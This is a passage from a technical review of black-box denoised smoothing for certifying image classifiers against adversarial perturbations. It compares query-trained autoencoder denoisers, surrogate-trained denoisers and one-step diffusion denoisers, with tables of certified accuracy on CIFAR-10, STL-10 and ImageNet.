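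Rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than price. Finishing 5.79 billion queries in a month would require more than 2,200 per second. Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools API Frequently Asked Questions* lists a limit of 20 queries per second on the standard paid plan, with 50 or more available on request. At 20 per second, one pass through CIFAR-10 would take five and a half days, and the full training run would take about nine years.

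Zhang and colleagues did not pay such a bill because they ran the target on their own computer and withheld its gradients from the training procedure. Their improved method, which also used 193 queries per image, took about 29 minutes per pass on a single graphics card, or roughly 5,500 queries per second. The full 600 passes would take about 12 days at that rate. With true gradients, they measured one minute per pass, so the same training would take 10 hours.

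Query-only training is therefore more practical for someone with cheap, fast access to the model. For example, a hospital might let a contractor query a diagnostic model on the hospital's machines without revealing the weights. The contractor would pay for computing time rather than for each image.

Training a denoiser for 600 passes from queries alone takes about 290 times as many queries as the 20 million Truong and colleagues used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection that copying the target takes too many queries. The autoencoder does not change the number of queries training needs, because its best version still takes 192 measurements per image. A finished copy provides unlimited gradients, so the defender could use it to train denoisers for several noise levels without further queries. Query-only training needs new queries for each level, but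 it measures the target's own behavior and so avoids the risk that a copy responds differently.

### Probabilities, short lists and rounded scores

The stability loss depends on the probability that the target assigns to its own top label for the clean image. The defender needs to get that label once per training image. After that, each query only has to return that label's probability.

Other losses need more than a single label's score. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* adds two such terms to the cross-entropy. One rewards the denoiser when the target's outputs for the clean and denoised images point in the same direction. The other compares the distribution of outputs for a group of clean images with that for their denoised versions.

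Some classifiers return scores only for their top few labels. Suppose the list has five entries and training should preserve the label "frog". As long as "frog" stays on the list, the stability loss works as before. If "frog" drops off, the defender knows only that its score is below the fifth score. A small change to the image will usually leave "frog" off the list, so the defender has no gradient to follow. This happens on the images the denoiser has handled worst. The defender could train the denoiser to lower the score of the leading wrong label instead, but another wrong label might rise in its place.

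Rounded scores can hide the differences that both estimators depend on. With μ = 0.005 on a CIFAR-10 image, a random shift typically changes the loss by about 0.005/√3,072 ≈ 0.00009 times the length of the gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 10, so a well-aimed perturbation of L2 length 0.1 changes the loss by about 1. If "frog" has a probability of 0.5, the random shift changes it by about 0.00045, so a classifier that rounds its scores to two decimal places would return 0.50 for nearly every query.

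When the shift μ is too small, noise in the outputs hides the differences. A larger μ makes them visible, but the loss curves over the longer shift, so the estimate moves away from the true gradient. Liu and colleagues describe this trade-off for any system with noisy outputs.

The image format can cause the same problem before the classifier runs. Ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps. A random shift of length 0.005 moves a typical value by about 0.02 of a step, so most values would round back to where they started, while a few would jump by a full step. Changing one value at a time avoids this, because the defender can move that value by exactly one step. A classifier running locally can accept unrounded numbers, so the problem doesn't arise in experiments on local models.

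### Labels only

If the target returns only its top label, a shift of length 0.005 will rarely change that label. For nearly every training image, all 193 queries would return the same label, so the estimated gradient would be zero.

Researchers who study attacks have found ways around this. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an image on the boundary between two classes, where a small shift changes the label about half the time. It shifts the image in random directions, then adds the directions that produce the label the attacker wants and subtracts the rest. The sum points roughly along the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

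Labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. Li and colleagues proved that, for very small shifts in q orthogonal directions in d dimensions, the expected cosine with the true gradient is c√(q/d), where c lies between 2/π and 1. For images of this size c is close to 0.8, so 192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image give a cosine of about 0.20, not far below the 0.24 for exact probabilities. For an ImageNet picture and 100 directions, they put the cosine at about 0.02.

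Reaching the boundary is the harder part for a defender. An attacker already aims for it, to find the smallest change that flips the label. A denoised training image usually lies some distance away, so the defender would first have to search for a nearby boundary point, which would take extra queries. The gradient at that point also differs from the gradient at the denoised image. It might still show which changes would move the image away from a competing class, but it isn't the gradient of the stability loss.

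Another approach replaces the label with a quantity that changes smoothly. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) measures how far an image can move in a given direction before its label changes. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, so the random-direction estimator works on it. But each measurement requires a search along that direction, which takes several queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) checks only whether the distance grows or shrinks when the direction changes slightly, which a single query can determine. Even so, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that label-only methods based on estimating gradients typically need many queries.

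A defender could also make the shifts large enough to change the label regularly. Liu and colleagues explain that a random-direction estimate equals, on average, the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over random shifts. If the model returns only labels and the shifts are normally distributed, the smoothed loss is the share of shifted images that get the wrong label. This share varies smoothly even though each label does not, so the defender could train the denoiser to reduce it. This again takes many queries, because each one shows only whether a single shifted image kept its label.

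Li and colleagues successfully attacked commercial services from Face++ and Microsoft with their method, but an attacker needs gradients for only one image at a time, while a defender training on CIFAR-10 needs them for 50,000 images on every pass. Both Zhang and colleagues and *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* train with the target model's output probabilities. For a defender who sees only labels, copying the target, as Nayak and colleagues did, is the better-tested option.

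## Making query-only training work

Estimating gradients on full images failed because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, too many to measure one at a time or to cover well with 192 random directions. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by passing every denoised image through a compressed code of 192 numbers. With nearly the same number of queries, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 5% to 35.5%.

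### The autoencoder method

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Zhang and colleagues put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the target, so the whole system computes

f(Dec(Enc(D(x + δ))))

where D is the denoiser, Enc the encoder, Dec the decoder and f the hidden target. Training has five steps:

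1. Train the autoencoder on clean images to reduce the squared error ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x‖². This takes no queries.
2. Freeze the decoder and treat it as part of the hidden target. The new hidden function f′(z) = f(Dec(z)) takes a code z of 192 numbers instead of an image of 3,072.
3. Add noise to a training image, denoise it and encode the result to get z.
4. Decode z, send the picture to the target and compute the stability loss. Then raise one code value by 0.005, decode and query again, and repeat this for each of the other 191 values. The changes in the loss, divided by 0.005, form an estimate a with one number per code value.
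5. Compute the scalar product a · Enc(D(x + δ)), the same sum of products as in the direct method but taken over the code. Backpropagate it through the encoder and the denoiser to get a gradient for the weights of both.

The defender owns the decoder but can't train it this way. The decoder's weights affect the loss through the decoded picture, so computing their gradient would require the slope of the loss with respect to all 3,072 picture values, which the method is designed to avoid measuring. This restriction has little effect on accuracy. In a test with true gradients, training the decoder as well raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 38.50% to 38.88%.

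### Why 192 queries are enough

The defender needs to measure only 192 slopes instead of 3,072, because the target now receives only pictures that the decoder can produce, and the code describes all of them. This takes one starting query and one query per code value. The only error comes from the curve of the loss over each small shift.

With the same number of queries, random directions estimate the gradient less accurately than changing one value at a time. For 192 random directions in 192 dimensions, the expected cosine formula gives √(192/383) ≈ 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees from the true gradient. Unlike single-value changes, random directions partly overlap, so their average counts some parts of the gradient several times and nearly misses others.

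The table gives results for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The cosines come from the formula and the accuracies from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source of the gradient | Autoencoder | Expected cosine | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 random directions | No | 0.24 | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| 20 random directions | Yes | 0.31 | 42.72% | 29.57% | 17.85% | 8.52% |
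| 100 random directions | Yes | 0.59 | 58.61% | 40.96% | 24.28% | 9.45% |
| 192 random directions | Yes | 0.71 | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% | 10.89% |
| 192 code values, one at a time | Yes | Near 1 | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |
| Backpropagation | No | 1 | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |
| Backpropagation | Yes | 1 | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% | 18.18% |

The autoencoder does more than improve the gradient estimates. Estimates from 20 random directions in the code have only a slightly higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than estimates from 192 directions on the full image, yet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was more than three times as high. The query-trained system also beat the denoiser that Zhang and colleagues trained with true gradients but no autoencoder.

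Measuring one value at a time also helps outside image defense. In *DeepZero*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 from scratch without backpropagation. Changing one weight at a time gave accuracy comparable to training with true gradients, while using the same number of random directions gave much lower accuracy. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) found that the usual random directions already have the lowest possible variance, so reducing the number of unknowns looks more promising than choosing the directions differently.

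### Losses from compression and from estimation

The autoencoder system can lose accuracy because the code leaves out detail, or because queries give an imperfect gradient. Zhang and colleagues also trained it with true gradients, which separates the two effects. These are their certified accuracies at radius 0.5:

| Images | Values per image | Code length | True gradients, no autoencoder | True gradients, autoencoder | Queries, autoencoder | Change from autoencoder | Change from estimation |
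|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 30.22% | 38.50% | 35.50% | +8.3 points | −3.0 points |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 21.61% | 34.85% | 26.70% | +13.2 points | −8.2 points |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 68.87% | 53.60% | 43.13% | −15.3 points | −10.5 points |

Compression helped on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as extra smoothing, which is plausible because a short code has little room for leftover noise. But the encoder also adds trainable layers. On CIFAR-10, inserting a frozen autoencoder and training only the denoiser gave 35.68%, so about two-thirds of the eight-point gain came from adding the frozen autoencoder and the rest from training its encoder.

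Shortening the code from 192 numbers to 96 would also nearly halve the number of queries. With true gradients, the shorter code gave 37.09% at radius 0.5, only 1.4 points less than the longer one, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train the shorter code from queries.

On STL-10, the query-trained system's standard accuracy was 45.67%, compared with 53.36% for true gradients without an autoencoder and 54.26% for true gradients with one. Compression therefore did not reduce standard accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that the code may be too short for these larger pictures. They also attribute the loss to variance in the estimates, made worse by the small number of labelled images. However, changing one value at a time introduces no error from random directions, so the cause of the loss remains unclear.

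Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they used a ten-class version with 38,472 training images and 1,500 test images. Their code had one number for every 131 values in the image. Even with true gradients, this compression lowered standard accuracy from 89.33% to 71.07%, and training from queries lowered it further, to 63.60%. A longer code would preserve more detail, but each extra number would require another query per image on every pass.

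With 1,152 random directions instead of single values, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 11.67%, barely above the 10% expected from always giving the same label. It is unclear whether that run used the autoencoder, because the column heading includes it but the text describes a comparison with the direct method.

The digit-reconstruction task was much easier. A code of 192 numbers compresses its images only about four to one. Under an attack of L2 length 1, the reconstruction error was 0.164, slightly below the 0.168 obtained with true gradients and no autoencoder. On unattacked images the error was 0.141, down from 0.197 with the direct method.

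### A variance or a standard deviation of 0.25

Zhang and colleagues say that they added noise with σ² = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5, the value given above for the direct method. But their results look more like those for a standard deviation of 0.25.

One reason is that the denoiser trained with true gradients had a standard accuracy of 71.80%. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers for the same type of classifier, and their best system at radius 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 72%. Their best system at radii 0.5 and 0.75, which presumably used more noise, had a standard accuracy of only 62%.

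Classifiers trained directly on noisy images show the same pattern. Salman and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 77% for the version that did best at small radii and 65% for the version that did best at radius 1.0. No practical number of copies can certify radius 1.0 at σ = 0.25, so the 65% version must have used more noise. Zhang and colleagues' own version scored 76.44%.

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence. It also states a variance of 0.25, but it labels some of the same experiments σ = 0.25 and reports separate, lower results for σ = 0.5. Its reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' method certified 53.45% at radius 0.25 in the main comparison and 42.98% at σ = 0.5. The original 54.87% is close to the first figure, but this isn't conclusive because accuracy in the heavier-noise tests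 fell even at radius 0.75, where more noise would normally help.

If the standard deviation was 0.25, the results at large radii, including the 16.37%, may understate what the method can do. To certify radius 0.75 at that noise level, the target must give the winning label to at least 99.87% of noisy copies, compared with 93.3% at σ = 0.5.

### A U-Net and additional losses

Verma and colleagues replaced the DnCNN denoiser with a U-Net. To the cross-entropy they added the two terms described earlier, a cosine term for single images and a distribution term for groups of images, for a total loss of

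L = L_label + L_cosine + 4 L_distribution

They tested the result on a ResNet-110 with CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN with autoencoder (Zhang and colleagues) | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |
| U-Net with autoencoder, cross-entropy only | 54.90% | 36.01% | 17.03% |
| U-Net with autoencoder, full loss | 61.32% | 42.90% | 23.21% |
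| U-Net with autoencoder, full loss, 192 random directions | 58.23% | 37.72% | 20.65% |
| U-Net without autoencoder, full loss, 192 random directions | 58.92% | 38.31% | 21.93% |

Almost all of the improvement in the autoencoder version seems to come from the extra losses, and Verma and colleagues found that the distribution term contributed far more than the cosine term. They give much of the credit to the U-Net's design, but when they trained it with cross-entropy alone, it did almost exactly as well as Zhang and colleagues' DnCNN.

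The formula for the distribution term uses the target's "features", a word that often means the outputs of a network's inner layers, which queries do not reveal. Verma and colleagues say they used only predicted labels and probabilities, but if they did use inner-layer outputs, this version would need more than query access.

More surprisingly, Verma and colleagues reached 58.92% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 using random directions on full images, without an autoencoder, compared with 19.16% for Zhang and colleagues. Adding the autoencoder should have raised the expected cosine from 0.24 to 0.71, but certified accuracy with random directions fell slightly.

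Verma and colleagues attribute the U-Net's success to lower variance in the estimated gradients, which they measured at about a third of the DnCNN's. That explanation is incomplete because the error of a random-direction estimate grows with the length of the true gradient. Shorter gradients would therefore lower the variance without making the estimated direction more accurate.

On STL-10, the U-Net with the autoencoder reached 47.31% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 26.70% for Zhang and colleagues' method. The U-Net's result is also well above the 34.85% that Zhang and colleagues got with true gradients, so better gradient estimation alone can't account for the gain.

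### Reasons for caution about the U-Net results

Fewer queries sometimes gave better results. The table shows Verma and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Queries per image | Without autoencoder, at 0.5 | Without autoencoder, at 0.75 | With autoencoder, at 0.5 | With autoencoder, at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36.23% | 24.56% | 39.01% | 30.23% |
| 100 | 39.56% | 27.82% | 44.29% | 30.22% |
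| 192 | 38.31% | 21.93% | 42.90% | 23.21% |

At radius 0.75, 20 queries did better than 192 in both versions. More queries should give a better gradient, and in Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder experiments they improved accuracy at every radius. The runs with fewer queries might have used heavier noise, which would also fit their lower standard accuracy, but Verma and colleagues don't mention a different setting. They also don't explain how 20 queries can measure 192 code values one at a time.

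Some of the results Verma and colleagues list for earlier methods also differ from the published ones. Their figure for Zhang and colleagues' query-trained autoencoder system is about two points too low at radius 0.5. For the version with true gradients, they list 32.19% at radius 0.75, but the published figure is 18.18%. For true gradients without an autoencoder, they list 40.89% at radius 0.5, but the published figure is 30.22%. Verma and colleagues don't say whether they reran these methods or with what settings.

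These discrepancies make it hard to say how large the improvement is, though they don't prove that the U-Net results are wrong. The cross-entropy-only result is easier to trust because it agrees closely with independent work.

### Tuning only the last layer

Chen and colleagues avoided the autoencoder. They first trained a DnCNN on pixel error for 90 passes, which took no queries. Then they estimated which of its weights mattered most for further training. Nearly all of the top 5% were in the first and last layers, so they tuned only the last layer.

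Restricting the changes to one layer makes it practical to vary the denoiser's weights directly and measure the effect on the loss. The number of unknowns depends on the size of that layer rather than the size of the image, and the image reaches the target with all its detail.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the ten-class version of ImageNet with 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, the same number Zhang and colleagues used. The hidden target was a ResNet-50.

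| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradients, no autoencoder | 89.33% | 81.67% | 68.87% | 49.80% |
| Queries, autoencoder | 63.60% | 52.80% | 43.13% | 32.73% |
| Queries, last layer only | 86.02% | 76.61% | 61.80% | 43.05% |

At radius 0.5, tuning the last layer gave a certified accuracy almost 19 points higher than the autoencoder method and within about seven points of training with true gradients. It also beat the autoencoder system trained with true gradients, which reached 53.60%. This fits the finding that compression hurt accuracy on large images more than gradient estimation did.

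Chen and colleagues did not report the denoiser's accuracy before tuning, so how much the queries contributed is unknown. Most of the 61.80% may have been there before the first query, because pixel training alone already gives a frozen classifier useful protection and the tuning was gentle. It lasted 20 passes, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell to a tenth of its value every four passes, so about 90% of the total step size came in the first four.

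If so, the result is stronger evidence for the value of a pixel-trained denoiser than for the value of query training. Certifying the untuned denoiser on the same 1,500 test images would show whether this is the case. Knowing this could also save a lot of money, since 20 passes at 1,152 queries per image take about 890 million queries.

### Queries compared with surrogates

For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues list figures for Salman and colleagues' surrogate method alongside their own, which allows a rough comparison between query training and surrogates. The query totals assume 600 passes through the training images.

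| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Training queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 74.89% | 44.56% | 18.20% | 14.39% | None |
| Direct query training | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% | 5.79 billion |
| Autoencoder (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% | 5.79 billion |
| Autoencoder and U-Net (Verma and colleagues) | 79.87% | 61.32% | 42.90% | 23.21% | 11.5 billion |

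The U-Net total is higher because Verma and colleagues' formula shifts each code value both up and down, which takes 384 queries per image.

The autoencoder method beat the surrogate method by about 10 points at radius 0.25 and 17 at radius 0.5, but by only two points at radius 0.75. At radius 0.25, it retained 98% of the gain from Salman and colleagues' target-trained denoisers, compared with 78% for surrogates. At radius 0.5, it retained 86%, compared with 45% for surrogates.

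The surrogate row may not be an independent measurement. Its figures are very close to Salman and colleagues' published results, which came from more than one system, so it is odd that a single system with 74.89% standard accuracy matches them so closely.

Also, only the query method in this comparison uses an autoencoder. With true gradients, adding an autoencoder raised certified accuracy by eight points at radius 0.5, and a defender could put one behind a surrogate-trained denoiser too. If the gain were the same, that denoiser's certified accuracy would rise to about 26%, still below the query method's 35.50%. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

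On larger images, surrogates may work better than query-only training. Salman and colleagues' surrogates retained 89% to 100% of the gain at radius 0.5 on full ImageNet. With only ten ImageNet classes, the query-only autoencoder method lost more than a third of the certified accuracy available with true gradients. The experiments used different baselines and numbers of classes, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, a defender with good public surrogates for everyday photographs has little reason to pay for billions of queries.

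Query training makes more sense when no public classifier does the target's task. It requires no labelled images or knowledge of the target's design. The defender needs a target that returns probabilities, and unlabelled images suited to the task for both the denoiser and the autoencoder. Queries must also be cheap, because query training takes far more of them than copying the target does.

Training can probably use fewer queries. Verma and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply in the early passes and slowly later, so a defender could stop well before 600 passes and accept a somewhat weaker denoiser.

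### Starting from a trained denoiser

Another possible way to save queries is to pretrain the denoiser on clean and noisy images before query training. Both teams that used an autoencoder tried this and got worse results than when they trained from scratch.

| Team and starting point | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, from scratch | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |
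| Zhang and colleagues, pretrained | 59.74% | 42.61% | 26.26% | 11.13% |
| Verma and colleagues, from scratch | 79.87% | 61.32% | 42.90% | 23.21% |
| Verma and colleagues, pretrained | 67.52% | 53.44% | 29.56% | 12.87% |

Both teams think that pretraining leaves the denoiser stuck in a local optimum, where small adjustments can't improve it even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because they trained from scratch for 600 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.001 but fine-tuned the pretrained denoiser for 200 passes at 0.00001. With fewer passes and much smaller steps, the pretrained denoiser's weights may not have changed enough.

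The problem also occurs without query-only training. Salman and colleagues had true gradients and also got better results on CIFAR-10 by training from scratch.

Verma and colleagues observed that the pretrained denoiser did very well at first and then stopped improving. For a defender who can run only a few passes, that early lead may matter more than the final accuracy. Chen and colleagues briefly tuned a pretrained denoiser and got the best query-trained result on the ImageNet subset.

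None of the three teams started from a surrogate-trained denoiser. Such a denoiser may have an advantage over one pretrained on pixels because it has already learned to preserve labels for at least one classifier. But it may also have learned patterns that suit the surrogate, which query training would then have to undo.

The autoencoder fits this plan well. A defender could train the denoiser and encoder using a surrogate's true gradients, keep the decoder fixed, and then replace the surrogate with the target and continue training with queries. A useful experiment would compare this with training from scratch on the same number of queries, using learning rates large enough to let the denoiser change.

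### Reusing a query-trained denoiser

No published test clearly shows how a query-trained denoiser performs on a second classifier. Two teams reported results for more than one target on CIFAR-10, but these look like separate training runs.

Zhang and colleagues' method reached 34.39% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a VGG-16, compared with 35.50% with a ResNet-110. True gradients gave 34.60% for the VGG-16 with the same autoencoder design, so estimating the gradient from queries lowered accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. They present these results as different combinations of denoiser and classifier, and do not describe moving a trained denoiser from one classifier to the other.

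With the autoencoder, Verma and colleagues measured certified accuracy at radius 0.25 of 61.34% for a VGG-16 and 62.36% for a vision transformer, compared with 61.32% for the ResNet-110. They don't say whether they retrained the denoiser for each classifier. If they did, the figures show that the training method works on several architectures. If they reused the ResNet-110's denoiser, it transferred without losing certified accuracy, a remarkable result that they would probably have mentioned.

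The denoiser may transfer poorly to other classifiers, because training from scratch on the stability loss seems to fit it closely to its guide, and estimating the gradient from queries doesn't change the loss. But transfer may still be good, because the frozen decoder was trained only to reproduce ordinary pictures, without any classifier, and may be unable to produce many of the strange patterns that help one classifier and not another.

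The missing experiment would take little compute. Both teams had a ResNet-110 and a VGG-16 for the same ten classes, so they could have put the denoiser trained for the first in front of the second and certified the pair without further training. If the denoiser transferred well, a hospital with ten diagnostic models for similar scans could pay to train one denoiser instead of ten.

Tuning only the last layer is a compromise. All targets could share the pixel-trained part of the denoiser, which makes up most of the network, and each would have its own last layer. Each new target would still require queries, but the defender could certify the shared denoiser first and tune the last layer only where the protection was too weak.

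## Denoisers trained without any classifier

A defender who trains a denoiser without any classifier needs no surrogate, copy or queries. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers this way, using only a pixel loss, but on ImageNet these protected classifiers less well than denoisers trained with a classifier's guidance. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model, a large denoiser that other researchers had built to generate pictures. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues' best system, although part of the difference is due to a stronger classifier.

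### How an image generator becomes a denoiser

A diffusion model learns from pictures with many different amounts of noise. For each training picture x, the training program picks a timestep t from a fixed schedule and computes

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. The network receives x_t and t and learns to recover x. Most diffusion models actually predict the noise ε, but this comes to the same thing, since anyone who knows x_t and ε can solve the formula for x.

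To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over hundreds of steps. A defender needs only the model's ability to estimate the clean picture from a noisy one. Training uses neither labels nor a classifier, so the same weights can go in front of any classifier.

One diffusion model also covers every noise level, whereas Salman and colleagues needed a separate denoiser for each.

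### The one-step recipe

Randomized smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ and leaves the picture at full strength, while diffusion training shrinks the picture as it adds noise. The defender therefore has to rescale each noisy copy. Multiplying x + δ by √α_t gives noise with standard deviation √α_t · σ, and this matches the training noise when

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

The recipe has five steps:

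1. Find the timestep t* at which the equation holds.
2. Add noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t*.
3. Run the diffusion model once at t* and keep its estimate of the clean picture.
4. Send that picture to the frozen classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the labels and compute the certified radius as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the one used for certified radii. A noise level of 0.25 therefore becomes σ = 0.5 inside the model, and the equation gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. In one common schedule with T timesteps, α_t is close to cos²(πt/2T), so t* is about (2T/π) arctan σ, with σ on the model's scale. For σ = 0.5, that is about 30% of the way through the schedule. For other schedules, a simple numerical search finds t*, because α_t always falls as t rises.

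Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once per copy because the usual gradual process made pictures harder to classify. Each step of that process estimates the clean picture, then mixes the estimate with the noisy picture and fresh noise. The fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible invented details, so the final picture is sharp but may show something else. Denoising in one step leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful to the original.

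### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The ImageNet system combined a diffusion model of 552 million weights with BEiT-large, a vision transformer that labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. Carlini and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. The best classifier that other researchers had trained specifically for smoothing reached 57.0% at radius 0.5.

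The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0 the diffusion system certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained classifier. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model "hallucinates", restoring the picture as an object of the wrong class. A classifier trained directly on noisy images skips the restoration step, so it avoids this source of error.

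### Several classifiers behind one diffusion model

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used the same diffusion model to denoise images for two classifiers. One was a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10, with a standard accuracy of 95.2%. The other was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, with a standard accuracy of 97.9%. They also fine-tuned a version of each classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images.

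All the figures in this table use σ = 0.25 except those for radius 1.0, which use σ = 0.5.

| Classifier | Unattacked images | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, frozen | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
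| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The diffusion model gave both frozen classifiers substantial protection, but it protected the WideResNet less. The two classifiers' ordinary accuracies differ by 2.7 points, while their certified accuracies at radius 0.5 differ by 7.3. After fine-tuning, the gap at that radius shrinks to 1.7 points, and the WideResNet is slightly ahead at radii 0.75 and 1.0. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from classifying denoised images poorly, which training could correct.

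Neither classifier guided this diffusion model, so the retained share of the gain can't be calculated. The table does show that an unguided denoiser can work better with one classifier than with another.

### Tolerance of blur

Another experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests that blur was the main problem for the WideResNet. They replaced one-step denoising with EDM, a gradual method that adds no fresh noise between steps. EDM keeps the sharper detail of a gradual process without destroying as much information, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per picture. The table gives the share of noisy CIFAR-10 images that each frozen classifier labelled correctly after denoising.

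| Classifier | Denoising method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| WideResNet | EDM | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | EDM | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

At σ = 1.0, changing the method cut the gap between the classifiers from 15 points to 0.2. A defender could make the same change for a hidden classifier, because it requires no knowledge of the classifier. These figures do not measure certified accuracy, however, and certifying with EDM would require 35 times as much denoising work for each noisy copy.

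### Fine-tuning as a measure of the mismatch

A defender cannot fine-tune a frozen classifier, but experiments with fine-tuned classifiers give a rough idea of what the defender loses. At radius 0.5, fine-tuning added 8.1 points for the WideResNet and 2.5 for the vision transformer.

Fine-tuning cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. Adding noise at σ = 0.25 and then denoising lowered the WideResNet's accuracy on unattacked images from 95.2% to 83.8%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 85.9%. Fine-tuning probably produces larger gains at positive radii because it makes the classifier label different denoised copies of the same image more consistently.

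Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tuned the classifier mainly on denoised copies that it already labelled correctly, and updated this selection as the classifier improved. They were trying to separate recoverable pictures from those in which the diffusion model had hallucinated a different subject. If the diffusion model has turned a frog into a deer, training the classifier to answer "frog" teaches it something false. When the classifier got every copy of a picture right, they also trained it on harder, adversarially altered versions.

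With the same denoiser and type of vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues used, this adversarial training gave 80.3% at radius 0.25, 54.5% at 0.75 and 39.9% at 1.0. The gains over the frozen classifier were 3.6, 9.2 and 7.8 points. These gains overstate the mismatch between denoised and clean pictures, because adversarial training would probably make a classifier more robust even if the two looked exactly alike. The gains from simple fine-tuning measure the mismatch better.

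The adversarial part depended heavily on which pictures were selected for it. When Jang and colleagues applied it to every picture, with σ = 1.0, certified accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Their selection rule is imperfect, though, because a wrong label may mean that the denoiser has produced another object, or only that the classifier misclassifies blurry pictures.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer less than a third the size of BEiT-large, with about 1% of its weights fine-tuned, reached certified accuracy of 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0. The frozen BEiT-large reached 71.1% and 29.5%. The two systems used the same denoiser but different classifiers, so the ten-point difference at radius 2.0 only suggests that mismatch grows under heavy noise.

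Jang and colleagues also list results for a method that instead fine-tuned all 552 million of the denoiser's weights. With a vision transformer of the same design as theirs, its certified accuracy was 54.6% at radius 0.5 and 14.6% at radius 2.0. Fine-tuning a denoiser evidently doesn't guarantee better results than using a good one unchanged.

### Resolution and subject matter

The denoiser and the classifier may also take images of different sizes. According to Jang and colleagues, the ImageNet diffusion model takes 256 by 256 pixel images, while Carlini and colleagues report radii for 224 by 224 images. Resizing after denoising leaves the certificate valid, because the theorem treats every step after the noise is added as part of one function.

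If an image is resized before the noise is added, the radius applies to the resized image rather than the original. Enlarging a smooth perturbation from 224 to 256 pixels on each side increases its L2 length by about 14%, so a radius of 0.5 at the larger size covers only about 0.44 at the original size. Adding the noise first avoids this problem, but enlarging the image then makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar, and the diffusion model was not trained to remove such noise.

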